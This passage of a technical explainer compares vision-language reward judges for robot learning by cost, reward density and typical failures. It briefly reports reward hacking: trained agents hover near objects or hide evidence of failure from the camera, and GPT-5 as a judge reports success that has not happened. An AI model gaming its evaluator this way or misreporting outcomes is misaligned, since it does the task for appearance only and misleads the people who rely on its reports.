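Removing different parts of SOLE-R1's training led to different kinds of failure. Without written reasoning, the scores became flatter and more failures were signal-limited. Without the simulated failures, reward hacking increased substantially, even with reversed videos still in the training data. Agents learned to hover near objects or to hide the evidence of failure from the camera. Reversed videos show a robot undoing competent work, not a robot that never managed to grasp the handle. CLIP's training contains no systematic examples of either behavior.

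An agent trained against any of these models can learn to exploit it, as *CriticHack* showed for Robometer. The general models in these comparisons date from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes in the table.

### Cost and density

The methods differ in how much data they need, how often they give a reward and how much work each reward takes:

| Judge | Extra training data | Reward | Work for the large model | Typical failure |
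|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | None | Every frame | About 5 ms a frame (small CLIP model) | A scene that only resembles the goal scores highly |
| RL-VLM-F | None in advance | Every frame, from a learned network | Up to 20,000 comparisons per task | Noise between similar images |
| GoalLadder | None in advance | Every frame, from distance to an image | About 4,500 comparisons per Metaworld task | Matching the target's look without its content |
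| RoboReward 8B | 45,072 scored episodes | Once per episode | One video per episode | Accepting near misses |
| SOLE-R1 | 1.2 million examples of reasoning, plus general data | Every step | About 1 s a frame | Flat or noisy scores |
| GPT-5 | None | Every step | About 9 s a frame | Reporting success that hasn't happened |

The CLIP figure comes from *Reward-Zero*, and the last two from Schroeder and colleagues, who ran SOLE-R1 on a single H100 GPU and queried GPT-5 over the internet. The hardware differs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Scoring the kneeling humanoid's 10 million training frames one after another would take about 14 hours at 5 milliseconds each, 116 days at 1 second and almost three years at 9 seconds. More GPUs would shorten all of these times, but SOLE-R1 has to process the frames within an episode in order, because each estimate depends on the previous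 one.

Judging speed matters much less on a real robot. In the *SOLE-R1* experiments, the arm made one movement per second and about 1,500 per hour, and a person had to reset the scene between episodes. A model that takes a second per frame can nearly keep up. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only half the frames and still took more than twice as long, so some experiments lasted up to five hours.

RL-VLM-F and GoalLadder avoid most of the computation by using the large model to train or choose a source of reward that takes less compute. Their rewards are dense although the large model processes only a small fraction of the frames. But this source of reward has its own errors, which the large model corrects only indirectly.

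### Where a CLIP score is still a sensible choice

The evidence against CLIP in these comparisons comes mostly from manipulation, where success depends on contact, small distances and which object moved. None of the comparisons includes the humanoid poses that VLM-RM learned with the largest CLIP model. Those poses fill the picture and can be recognised in one frame. There is no direct evidence that a generative judge would do better on goals of that kind, and in a fast simulator it would need far more compute.

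CLIP is also useful when other information helps define the task. With a picture of the finished task in the robot's own surroundings, CLIP can compare images with images, which it does much better than matching images to text. If a hand-written reward already exists, adding a CLIP similarity score can help, as it did for the standing humanoid in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. The designer should still compare the result with training on the hand-written reward alone, because the same addition ruined performance on the running task.

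Similarity scores can also be combined with a larger, slower model. Liu and colleagues used similarity to choose one frame per episode, then evaluated only that frame with a larger model. At one second per evaluation, checking one frame from each of the humanoid's 100,000 episodes would take about 28 hours, compared with 116 days for all 10 million frames. The method would still depend on the similarity score to select the right frame, but a crouch would no longer count as kneeling just because it scored highly.
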